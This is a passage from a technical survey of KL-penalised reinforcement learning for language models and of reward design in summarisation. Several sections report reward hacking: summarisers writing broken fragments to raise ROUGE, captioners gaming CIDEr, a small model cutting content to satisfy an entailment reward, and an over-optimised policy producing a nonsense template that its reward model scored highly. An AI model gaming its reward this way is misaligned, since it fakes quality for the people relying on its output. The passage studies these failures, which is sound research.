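$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

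The log ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. If the reference model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.4, sampling that word adds log 4, or about 1.39 nats. The coefficient $\beta$ converts nats into units of reward.

A KL penalty can penalize rare nonsense far more than a supervised loss does. Suppose a model writes like the reference model nine times out of ten, but otherwise produces a nonsense string to which the reference model gives a probability of $e^{-1000}$. The supervised loss on a human text rises by only −log 0.9, or about 0.1, while the KL divergence from the reference model is about 100.

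The penalty also contains an entropy bonus. Splitting the logarithm shows that −KL equals the entropy of the model's outputs plus their average log-probability under the reference model. Spreading probability over nonsense tokens raises the entropy but lowers the average log-probability much more.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) brought this penalty from control theory to neural sequence generators. They objected that earlier systems used supervised training only as a starting point, and that reinforcement learning then overwrote what the model had learned from it. They mainly tested the method on a network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs. The reward came from rules of music theory, such as staying in key, and a frozen copy of the network supplied the reference probabilities.

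The original network placed 63% of its notes in excessively repeated runs. Three versions trained with both the rules and the frozen copy almost never did this, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's. When Jaques and colleagues trained on the rules alone, the frozen copy gave the resulting notes an average probability of about 0.026, no higher than for random choices among the 38 possible actions.

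Their second test, on drug-like molecules, was less encouraging. The model learned to score well by generating the one-letter molecule "N" or long chains of carbon, so they added penalties for these by hand. The final model still tended to generate simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The frozen copy already gave carbon a high probability, so keeping the model close to it did little to prevent this.

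*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) traces the use of the penalty with human preferences to Daniel Ziegler and colleagues. In 2019, they trained a reward model on human comparisons, then fine-tuned a language model using its scores minus a KL penalty as the reward. InstructGPT used the same method.

### The best policy under the penalty

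The optimum has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

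$Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The table applies this to the three outputs with rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
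|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | 0.99 | 1.47 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

The best output, C, overtakes A once $\beta$ falls below about 0.87.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that the optimal gain in reward equals $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the original and tuned models. For example, if $\beta = 0.5$ and the two divergences are 0.213 and 0.209, the gain is $0.5 \times (0.213 + 0.209) = 0.211$. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

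In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, PPO and GRPO earned substantially less reward than this optimum at every level of KL, even after an extensive search for good settings. The tests used a one-billion-parameter model for writing summaries and a seven-billion-parameter model for giving safe replies. Sampling many outputs from the original model and keeping the best came close to the optimum, but needed up to almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

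### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 of being inoffensive, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. With $\beta$ = 1, the optimum gives them probabilities of 0.21, 0.375 and 0.42. These are the reference model's probabilities conditional on the output being inoffensive.

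On this view, the penalty helps define the goal. Without it, even a perfect reward leads to a model that writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues concede that a single best output may be all people want in translation, but a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. They treat the choice of target as separate from the method of reaching it, so a program could instead sample from the original model and filter the results.

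This interpretation gives little help in choosing $\beta$, as its proponents acknowledge. A reward model's score is not obviously the logarithm of any probability, so how much weight to give it as evidence is a matter of judgement.

### When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

The same exponential applies to errors in the reward at the optimum. Overrating an output by 1 multiplies its weight by about 7 when $\beta$ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 when $\beta$ = 0.1.

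Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail even when it keeps the KL divergence close to zero. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the error. Whether the penalty fails in this way depends on whether $X$ is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

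Suppose an output from the reference model has an error of at least $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, which is a heavy tail. A new policy raises this probability to $10/t$ but otherwise copies the reference model. The average error rises by roughly 10 or more, because each of these outputs has an error of at least $t$. The table compares the KL divergence in this case with that in a light-tailed case, where the original probability is $e^{-t}$.

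| $t$ | New chance of an error above $t$ | KL, heavy-tailed | KL, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With heavy tails, the proxy rises by at least 10 while the KL divergence from the original model approaches zero. At least 99% of outputs follow the old distribution, so true quality hardly changes unless it can take extreme values too. With light tails, each extra point of reward requires about one nat of divergence. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

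Current reward models seem to produce light-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 replies by a Llama chat model with the Starling reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model.

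The theorem shows that some policies have a high proxy reward and no gain in quality, but training may not find them. Any bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, also rules out this failure. However, light tails do not guarantee safety, because real errors are probably not independent of quality. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that an explicit penalty raised the proxy reward at the same KL divergence but not the true reward. The penalty made little difference compared with stopping training early.

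### Does the optimum itself collapse?

People often rely on the penalty to keep outputs varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make the optimum itself concentrate on few outputs. For any two outputs,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(R(y_1) - R(y_2))/\beta}$$

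At a commonly used $\beta$ of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 between two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model makes the better one more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio at every $\beta$, so a correct solution that the reference model writes 15 times less often than another with the same reward stays 15 times rarer.

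GX-Chen and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for either answer. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the answers. Most settled on 1, which was more likely at the start. The optimum preserves the original ratio between the two answers, so it can't explain any run that settled on 2. Drift from repeatedly reinforcing sampled outputs probably contributed.

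Their remedy raises the rewards of the less likely good outputs just enough that the optimal policy gives all good outputs equal probability. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a different explanation for the loss of variety under right-or-wrong rewards. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct scores the same, however varied its outputs are. As the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum becomes the reference model restricted to correct outputs, which keeps the variety among those outputs. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, and then a small $\beta$ favours correctness over variety.

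Dymetman's example has five possible outputs, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same correct answer 88% of the time. Calculating the objective for both policies shows that the second scores higher when $\beta$ is below about 0.06.

With graded rewards, the optimal model under a weak KL penalty produces a narrow range of outputs. If rewards only mark answers right or wrong, the optimum is narrow only when the reference model's correct answers already were, so much of the collapse in diversity must come from the training process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward. A KL penalty opposes that pressure without removing its source.

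### Errors in the penalty's gradient

Many programs have not applied the penalty that their developers intended. The trouble starts with how programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, the two usual estimates are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average to the correct KL divergence. For the word "fraud", with $r$ = 0.25, $k_1$ is 1.39 and $k_3$ is 0.64. Many programs use $k_3$ because it is never negative and usually varies less than $k_1$.

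Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that differentiating a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient. Changing the parameters changes both the log ratio of each text and how often the model samples that text, but automatic differentiation of the estimate captures only the change in the log ratio. For $k_1$, this leaves the gradient of the log-probability, which averages to zero, so it adds noise to the updates without keeping the model close to where it started.

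Differentiating $k_3$ does restrain the model, but not through the intended penalty. For a single choice, it gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which has a different optimum. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the three outputs would have probabilities of about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.87, compared with 0.001, 0.027 and 0.972 under the intended penalty. In longer texts, a loss computed token by token also leaves out the effect of each choice on later tokens. Tang and Munos found such problems in the published description of GRPO and in widely used open-source code, including the TRL library.

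Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. In some runs they subtracted each estimate from the reward, as in the 2019 recipe, and in others they added it to the loss and differentiated it, as GRPO does.

| Estimate | Where the program uses it | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
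| $k_1$ | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | No | Stable |

The correct version also produced better models than GRPO's choice of $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta$ = 0.05, Qwen scored 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher on the same tests. Results that people attribute to "the KL penalty" may therefore reflect a particular implementation of it.

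### Why many recent runs drop the penalty

Lambert observes that KL penalties have become less common as training moved from human preferences to verifiable rewards, and that many training setups for reasoning turn them off. One reason is that the penalty mainly served to keep outputs in the range where a reward model is reliable, and a program that checks a final answer depends much less on the wording around it.

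Another reason, which Dymetman attributes to the developers of Dr. GRPO and DAPO, is that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The penalty adds up over tokens. An average divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens. At $\beta$ = 0.01, that gives a penalty of 1, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer.

The penalty is most restrictive on problems that the reference model rarely solves. If its success rate is $p$ and a correct answer earns 1, the optimal policy succeeds with probability

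$$\frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

At $\beta$ = 0.1, this success rate is 99.6% for a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, but only 2% for one that it solves once in a million attempts. Shah and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores in both stable versions.

Dropping the penalty is riskier when the samples are out of date. Shah and colleagues found that a small penalty ($\beta$ = 0.005) steadied otherwise unstable runs in large systems that generate text and update the model at the same time. A small penalty doesn't always help, though. GRPO collapsed despite having one in Zhang and colleagues' single-step runs.

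### Drift and forgetting

A reward for mathematics does not directly protect a model's other abilities, such as translation. The usual penalty protects them only partly, because it covers only the current training prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on how much reward a model loses on an earlier task. The bound depends on the KL divergence on that task's own text. Controlling this divergence directly requires the old data. A penalty on new prompts prevents forgetting only if they are similar enough to the old ones.

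Reinforcement learning may still cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Lambert explains that supervised training pushes the model to cover all the new examples, which can reduce the probability of old behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts outputs the model already produces and can leave the rest unchanged. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a version of this in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour. However, the proof assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, and a reward for the new task alone provides no such target.

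A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily preserve more of the model's existing abilities. When Shah and colleagues raised $\beta$ above 0.05, scores fell on the science questions as well as in mathematics, although learning mathematics may itself have helped with the science.

Some developers use a moving reference model instead. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that rewards shorter reasoning and periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. This keeps the model from changing so fast that it learns to stop early and forgets how to reason, but it doesn't limit how far the model can eventually move from the original.

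## Summarisation: overlap scores, factual checks and human preferences

Researchers have trained summarisers with rewards for word overlap, factual consistency and human preference. The task stayed much the same while the reward changed, so the effects of each kind of reward on a text generator are unusually easy to see.

### Training on ROUGE

An early test used CNN and Daily Mail articles, with journalists' short highlights as the reference summaries. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) first trained a network on the references and then fine-tuned it with self-critical training. The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the generated summary and the reference, with gaps allowed. For example, "union sues over" matches three words of "union sues airline over unpaid overtime".

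They compared this model with the supervised one and with a third trained on a mixture of the reward and the supervised loss. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10, with five workers rating each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
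| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone gave the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and by far the worst readability. The usual fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of a Formula 1 report began well and then continued: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

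A little arithmetic suggests why such fragments pay. The ROUGE scores here are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. If a summary of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words have $m$ words in common, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Adding a word to a summary raises the expected score if the word's chance of matching is greater than $m/(c+r)$, which is half the current score. Here $m$ is the number of matching words, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference. A 50-word summary that shares 20 words with a 50-word reference scores 0.40. Adding ten words, three of which match, raises the score to 0.42. In an article about a race, words such as "in", "the" and "race" are likely to match, so adding them can raise the score even if they don't form a sentence.

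This threshold falls as the score falls. At a ROUGE-2 score of 16, an extra word pair needs only an 8% chance of matching. This may explain why the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence when Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward.

The mixed loss removed most of the damage, although the weight on its supervised part was only 0.0016. That small weight still matters because the reward part is scaled by the difference in score between the sampled and greedy summaries, which can also be small. If the sampled summary scores 0.02 higher, the gradient of its tokens is multiplied by about 0.02, roughly twelve times the weight on the human reference. On a second collection, from the New York Times, the mixed model kept nearly all of the gain in ROUGE-1, scoring 47.03, against 47.22 for the reward alone and 44.26 for supervised training.

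The ratings are strong evidence that training on the reward alone did harm, since readability fell by more than two and a half points. They are weaker evidence that the mixture improved on supervised training, because the difference was 0.3 points and had no reported margin of error. Readable summaries could also be false. In the Formula 1 example, the mixed model wrote that Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which combines separate facts about other drivers, an error that neither ROUGE nor a readability rating would detect.

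### The missing end marker

Image captioning models had produced similar fragments a year earlier. Rennie and colleagues trained them on an overlap score called CIDEr, and when they left the end-of-sentence marker out of the score's computation, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" accounted for most of the gains. This happened even though their version of CIDEr had safeguards against such gaming, including a penalty based on sentence length.

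Counting the end marker as a word eliminated the problem. A caption that stops after "with a" then contains the sequence "a, end", which almost never appears in human captions, while a caption that stops after "street" can match a human ending. The marker also had to receive its share of the reward, because otherwise the model was not rewarded for finishing its sentences and they ran on.

The choice of score also mattered. Rennie and colleagues trained versions of the same captioning model on four scores and tested each version on all four. Training on CIDEr improved all four. Training on METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms, raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9. But it lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5 and BLEU from 28.6 to 25.3, which testing on METEOR alone would not have shown.

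### Google's translations: a gain that readers did not see

A reward can also rise without producing obvious faults such as broken sentences. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) fine-tuned a large translation system on a score called GLEU, which they designed because BLEU works poorly on single sentences. GLEU is the lower of precision and recall, computed from matching runs of one to four tokens. A translation that renders half of a sentence perfectly and omits the rest has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. They also kept a small supervised term in the loss and used the average reward of 15 samples as the baseline.

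For English to French, the average BLEU of eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92. For English to German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development data but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data. Wu and colleagues then combined the eight French models and asked people to rate 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

| English to French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
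| Neural system, supervised | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | | 4.82 |

They offered three possible explanations: the sample was small, the gain of 0.81 BLEU was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what raters valued. The experiment can't distinguish between these. BLEU did track the ratings across the large difference between the old system and the neural one, so it may be uninformative only about small differences between high-quality systems.

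The translation program can correct for a model's tendency to favour short outputs and skip parts of the source sentence. On the development data, these corrections raised the supervised model's BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4, but the fine-tuned model's only from 32.0 to 32.2. Changing the decoding could therefore provide about half of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning, which suggests that fine-tuning had partly corrected the same faults. Wu and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data because they doubted that it improved real translation quality.

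### Selecting whole sentences

An extractive summariser copies whole sentences from the article, so it cannot write a fragment such as "Lewis Hamilton has." Its policy chooses sentences instead of words, which also makes the search much smaller. An article of 30 sentences has only 24,360 ordered selections of three.

Supervised training is awkward for extractive summarisation because nobody has marked which sentences belong in the summary, so programs have to guess the labels by searching for sentences that overlap with the reference. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Ranking Sentences for Extractive Summarization with Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a CNN article in which the best selection of sentences had an average ROUGE score of 59.3 and the next three selections scored between 57.1 and 57.5. Training on only the best selection marks every other sentence as wrong, including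 one from the selection that scored 57.1.

Narayan and colleagues' system, Refresh, used the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, a program took the ten sentences with the highest individual scores, tried their combinations and kept the best 5 or 15 of these. Training then sampled from this fixed list, rather than from the model's own policy, and weighted each selection by its reward. REINFORCE's derivation requires samples from the current model, so this method departs from it and is closer to supervised training on several good answers. The researchers had tried MIXER, but it did worse than an existing supervised system.

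Refresh scored 40.0 on ROUGE-1, barely above the 39.6 for copying the opening sentences of each article. The difference was much larger when Narayan and colleagues wrote 71 questions about 20 articles and asked participants to answer them from the summaries alone. Participants answered 66% correctly with Refresh, 36% with the opening sentences and 29% with a supervised system that writes its own sentences. So ROUGE can understate an improvement as well as show one where none exists. However, the questions came from the reference summaries, which were also the target of the reward. The study also left out extractive systems with supervised training, so it shows that Refresh's summaries were useful, but not how much of that came from the reward.

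Dong, Shen and colleagues (2018) sampled from the policy in *BANDITSUM*. Their network reads the whole article and gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. The program draws three sentences one at a time without replacement, with probabilities roughly proportional to the remaining scores. It treats the whole selection as one action, draws 20 selections per article, and uses the reward of the greedy selection as the baseline. Leaving out the baseline lowered the score by about two ROUGE points.

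BanditSum trained successfully from a random start, where word-by-word REINFORCE had failed. It helps that BanditSum selects only a few sentences, and that any three sentences from an article share some words with its summary, so even random selections produce different rewards. Earlier systems went through an article from the top and decided on each sentence in turn, which favoured early sentences. BanditSum clearly outperformed one such system on articles whose best sentences came late.

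BanditSum's ROUGE-1 score was 41.5, compared with 39.6 for SummaRuNNer, a supervised extractive system. In 57 comparisons, people preferred BanditSum overall 67% of the time and found it less repetitive 70% of the time, but preferred its coverage of the article only 46% of the time. Compared with Refresh, BanditSum ranked almost the same overall and again had worse coverage. Restricting the output to copied sentences kept the text readable, but the reward still led to summaries that repeated less and left out more.

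### Rewards for salience and entailment

ROUGE gives "the" as much weight as a name, and it gives credit for every word that matches the reference, even if the summary is false. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) tried to correct each fault with a separate reward.

For salience, they trained a network on a reading-comprehension dataset in which people had marked the answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. The network estimated how likely each word was to belong to such an answer, and these probabilities became the weights in a modified ROUGE score. For consistency, they used an entailment classifier, a network that predicts whether one text follows from another. The reward was the average probability that the reference summary entailed each sentence of the generated summary.

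Very short sentences scored misleadingly well on entailment because a sentence with little content is easy to support. Pasunuru and Bansal therefore multiplied the reward by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference. This discourages very short summaries, but it also rewards overlong ones because the ratio has no upper limit. A summary twice as long as the reference gets double the reward of one that matches the reference's length, given the same average entailment. Pasunuru and Bansal also mixed in the supervised loss and alternated between rewards from one batch to the next, which probably limited the length.

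Combining the two new rewards raised ROUGE-1 to 40.43, compared with 39.99 for a plain ROUGE reward. The entailment classifier's average score hardly changed, rising from 27.2% for the supervised model to 28.2% after training on ROUGE and 29.0% after training on entailment. In 100 comparisons with an earlier supervised system, raters found the new summaries more relevant in 55 cases and less relevant in 34. The raters did not compare the new summaries with those from a model trained on ROUGE alone, so the ratings provide little evidence of what the new rewards added.

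### Checking the summary against the article

Checking a summary against a reference works only if the reference is right, and in XSum, a collection of BBC articles, it often isn't. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary, and that sentence can contain facts that appear nowhere else in the article. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that only 20% of these summaries follow from their articles.

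"Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback" (Roit et al., 2023) describes a summariser rewarded for writing summaries that follow from the article. A classifier with 11 billion parameters took the article and the finished summary as input, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the article entailing the summary. A KL penalty kept the summariser close to its supervised starting point. Because the reward needs no reference summary, any article could be used for training.

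For each system, three people judged each of 100 summaries by answering yes-or-no questions, including whether the article supported everything in the summary. The table gives results for the largest summariser, which also had 11 billion parameters. The filtered version trained only on reference summaries that the classifier had accepted. The version with the weaker penalty also sampled more randomly, so the penalty alone does not account for the difference between the last two systems.

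| Training | Entailed, classifier (%) | Supported, people (%) | Salient, people (%) | Concise, people (%) | ROUGE-1 | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered | 74.5 | 31.3 | 61.3 | 34.3 | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger KL penalty | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker KL penalty | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 17.7 |
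| Reference summaries | | 23.6 | 62.6 | 30.3 | | |

The share of fully supported summaries doubled. ROUGE-1 fell by 3.5 points, but this doesn't indicate harm here, because people rated the reference summaries as the least faithful of all. The classifier overestimated support throughout, exceeding the human figure by 37 points before training and by 38 points after training with the weaker penalty. Because this large error hardly grew, almost all of the gain measured by the classifier also appeared in the human judgements.

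The model still found an easy way to avoid errors, which was to claim less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, such as shortening "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" to "arrested". In 13 it had replaced something specific with something vaguer, so that astronauts who "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Raters evidently did not mind, since they found these summaries more salient as well as more concise, but a reader might miss the lost details, such as the reason for an arrest.

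The smallest summariser, with 220 million parameters, took the same strategy to the point of reward hacking and learned to write summaries half as long as the references. The two larger models, trained with the same settings, kept roughly their original length. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can satisfy both the reward and the penalty, and that its frozen copy is better at assigning low probability to uninformative text.

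The reward did not detect some errors. Of 39 summaries that most raters found unsupported, 28 contained an invented local detail such as a name, number or job title. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article never gave his position. He had in fact been an ambassador, and the classifier may have accepted the title because it had learned this from other data. Training on such a classifier cannot teach the summariser to leave out facts that are missing from the article but that both networks have learned elsewhere.

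### Learning the reward from ratings

An entailment classifier measures one quality chosen in advance by researchers, whereas a reward learned from people's ratings can in principle cover everything readers care about. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) first checked how well existing scores agreed with human ratings. They used 500 news articles with five summaries each, four by machines and one by a person. Five crowd workers had rated the quality of every summary.

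Böhm and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between ROUGE-1 and human ratings of individual summaries. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the best two for its article. Of the summaries that ROUGE-1 rated good, 39% met this standard. This share was below 50% for all twelve scores they tested. Yet ROUGE, like BLEU, ranks whole systems fairly reliably when averaged over many texts.

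They then trained a network to predict the ratings from the article and the summary, without a reference. One version predicted the rating itself. Another learned only which of two summaries people had rated higher, using

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the network's scores for the two summaries and the left-hand side is the predicted probability that people prefer the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Adding the same number to both scores changes nothing, so the scores have no natural zero. The comparison version generally worked better, and its best form agreed with people significantly more than ROUGE did.

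Summarisers trained on the learned reward also received higher human ratings than supervised systems and systems trained on ROUGE, even though the dataset contained only 2,500 summaries. But the reward network had learned from the output of four systems, and a policy in training soon writes text unlike theirs.

### Comparisons on a larger scale

Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* in the same month. They collected new comparisons while the policy was training, so that the reward model could learn from the policy's current output. For summarisation, they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 using about 60,000 comparisons and a KL penalty.

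The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the text, skipping irrelevant openings. The raters liked these summaries very much, but the researchers had hoped for rewriting. They suspected that the raters, who had to work quickly, relied on simple rules. Checking a paraphrase takes more careful reading than checking a copied sentence. The policy had therefore learned what the raters rewarded, which was not what the researchers intended.

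Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, addressed this in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). They trained their raters at length, stayed in contact with them and checked their work. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The texts were posts from the website Reddit, whose authors often add a short summary of their own. The procedure had three steps, which the team repeated:

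1. Several models write summaries of a post, and a person chooses the better of two.
2. A reward model learns from these choices, about 65,000 in all, with the same comparison formula that Böhm and colleagues used.
3. PPO trains the summariser on the reward model's score, minus a KL penalty.

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the comparisons, the figure was roughly 70%. Part of that preference arose because its summaries were longer and contained more information. Correcting for length reduced the figure to about 65%.

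Later measurements by Roit and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared the released summaries from this project with those of their own supervised model, trained on the same Reddit posts. The summaries from the model trained on human preferences averaged 37 tokens, compared with 28 for the supervised model, and scored three points lower on ROUGE-1. The entailment classifier accepted almost equal shares of the two sets, 94.6% and 94.1%. Training with Roit and colleagues' own entailment reward raised the share to 99.4%. Training on human preferences apparently made summaries fuller but, by this measure, no more faithful. However, the two projects started from different models, and nobody asked people to compare their summaries directly.

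Stiennon and colleagues also pushed training too far on purpose. They trained a series of policies on an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, then asked people to compare the results with the reference summaries. The summaries improved with light training, as the reward model predicted, but with further training the predicted quality kept rising while people's preference for the summaries fell. In the end the policy was far worse than the supervised model it had started from. Its summaries of unrelated posts shared one ungrammatical template, in which someone "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by a row of question marks and a plea for help.

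In a related test, they sampled many summaries from the supervised model and kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or the reward model. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, with ROUGE than with the reward model. The learned reward was thus a better proxy for quality and could be optimised further, but it failed in the same way once the optimisation was strong enough.

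### Judge models as raters

Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, but a language model can make the comparisons instead. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google tested this on the Reddit posts in *RLAIF* (2023). They had a large model pick the better of two summaries, trained a reward model on its choices, and then trained a summariser as before. People preferred this summariser's output to a supervised model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a summariser trained on human comparisons. In direct comparisons, the two did equally well. In another version, the large model scored each summary during training, so no separate reward model was needed.

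Agreement of this kind shows that the judge was about as good a proxy as the human comparisons, but not that either is safe to optimise without limit. A judge can also be biased towards a particular length or style. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide. The program lists the points that a good summary must contain and asks the judge about each one, rather than asking for an overall verdict. Partial credit then depends on content, so vague summaries are rewarded less than under an entailment reward, although the judge can still be wrong about a single point.

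### ROUGE again, in 2026

Judge models have not replaced ROUGE as a reward. *LexLattice* (Rittikar and Ramanna, September 2026) describes an extractive summariser for European Union legislation in 24 languages. An average act has about 13,000 words and 116 paragraphs, and its reference summary has about 820 words. A fixed language model turns each paragraph into a list of numbers. A small trainable network with 1.8 million parameters then arranges the paragraphs in a grid by section and position, lets neighbouring cells influence one another and scores each paragraph.

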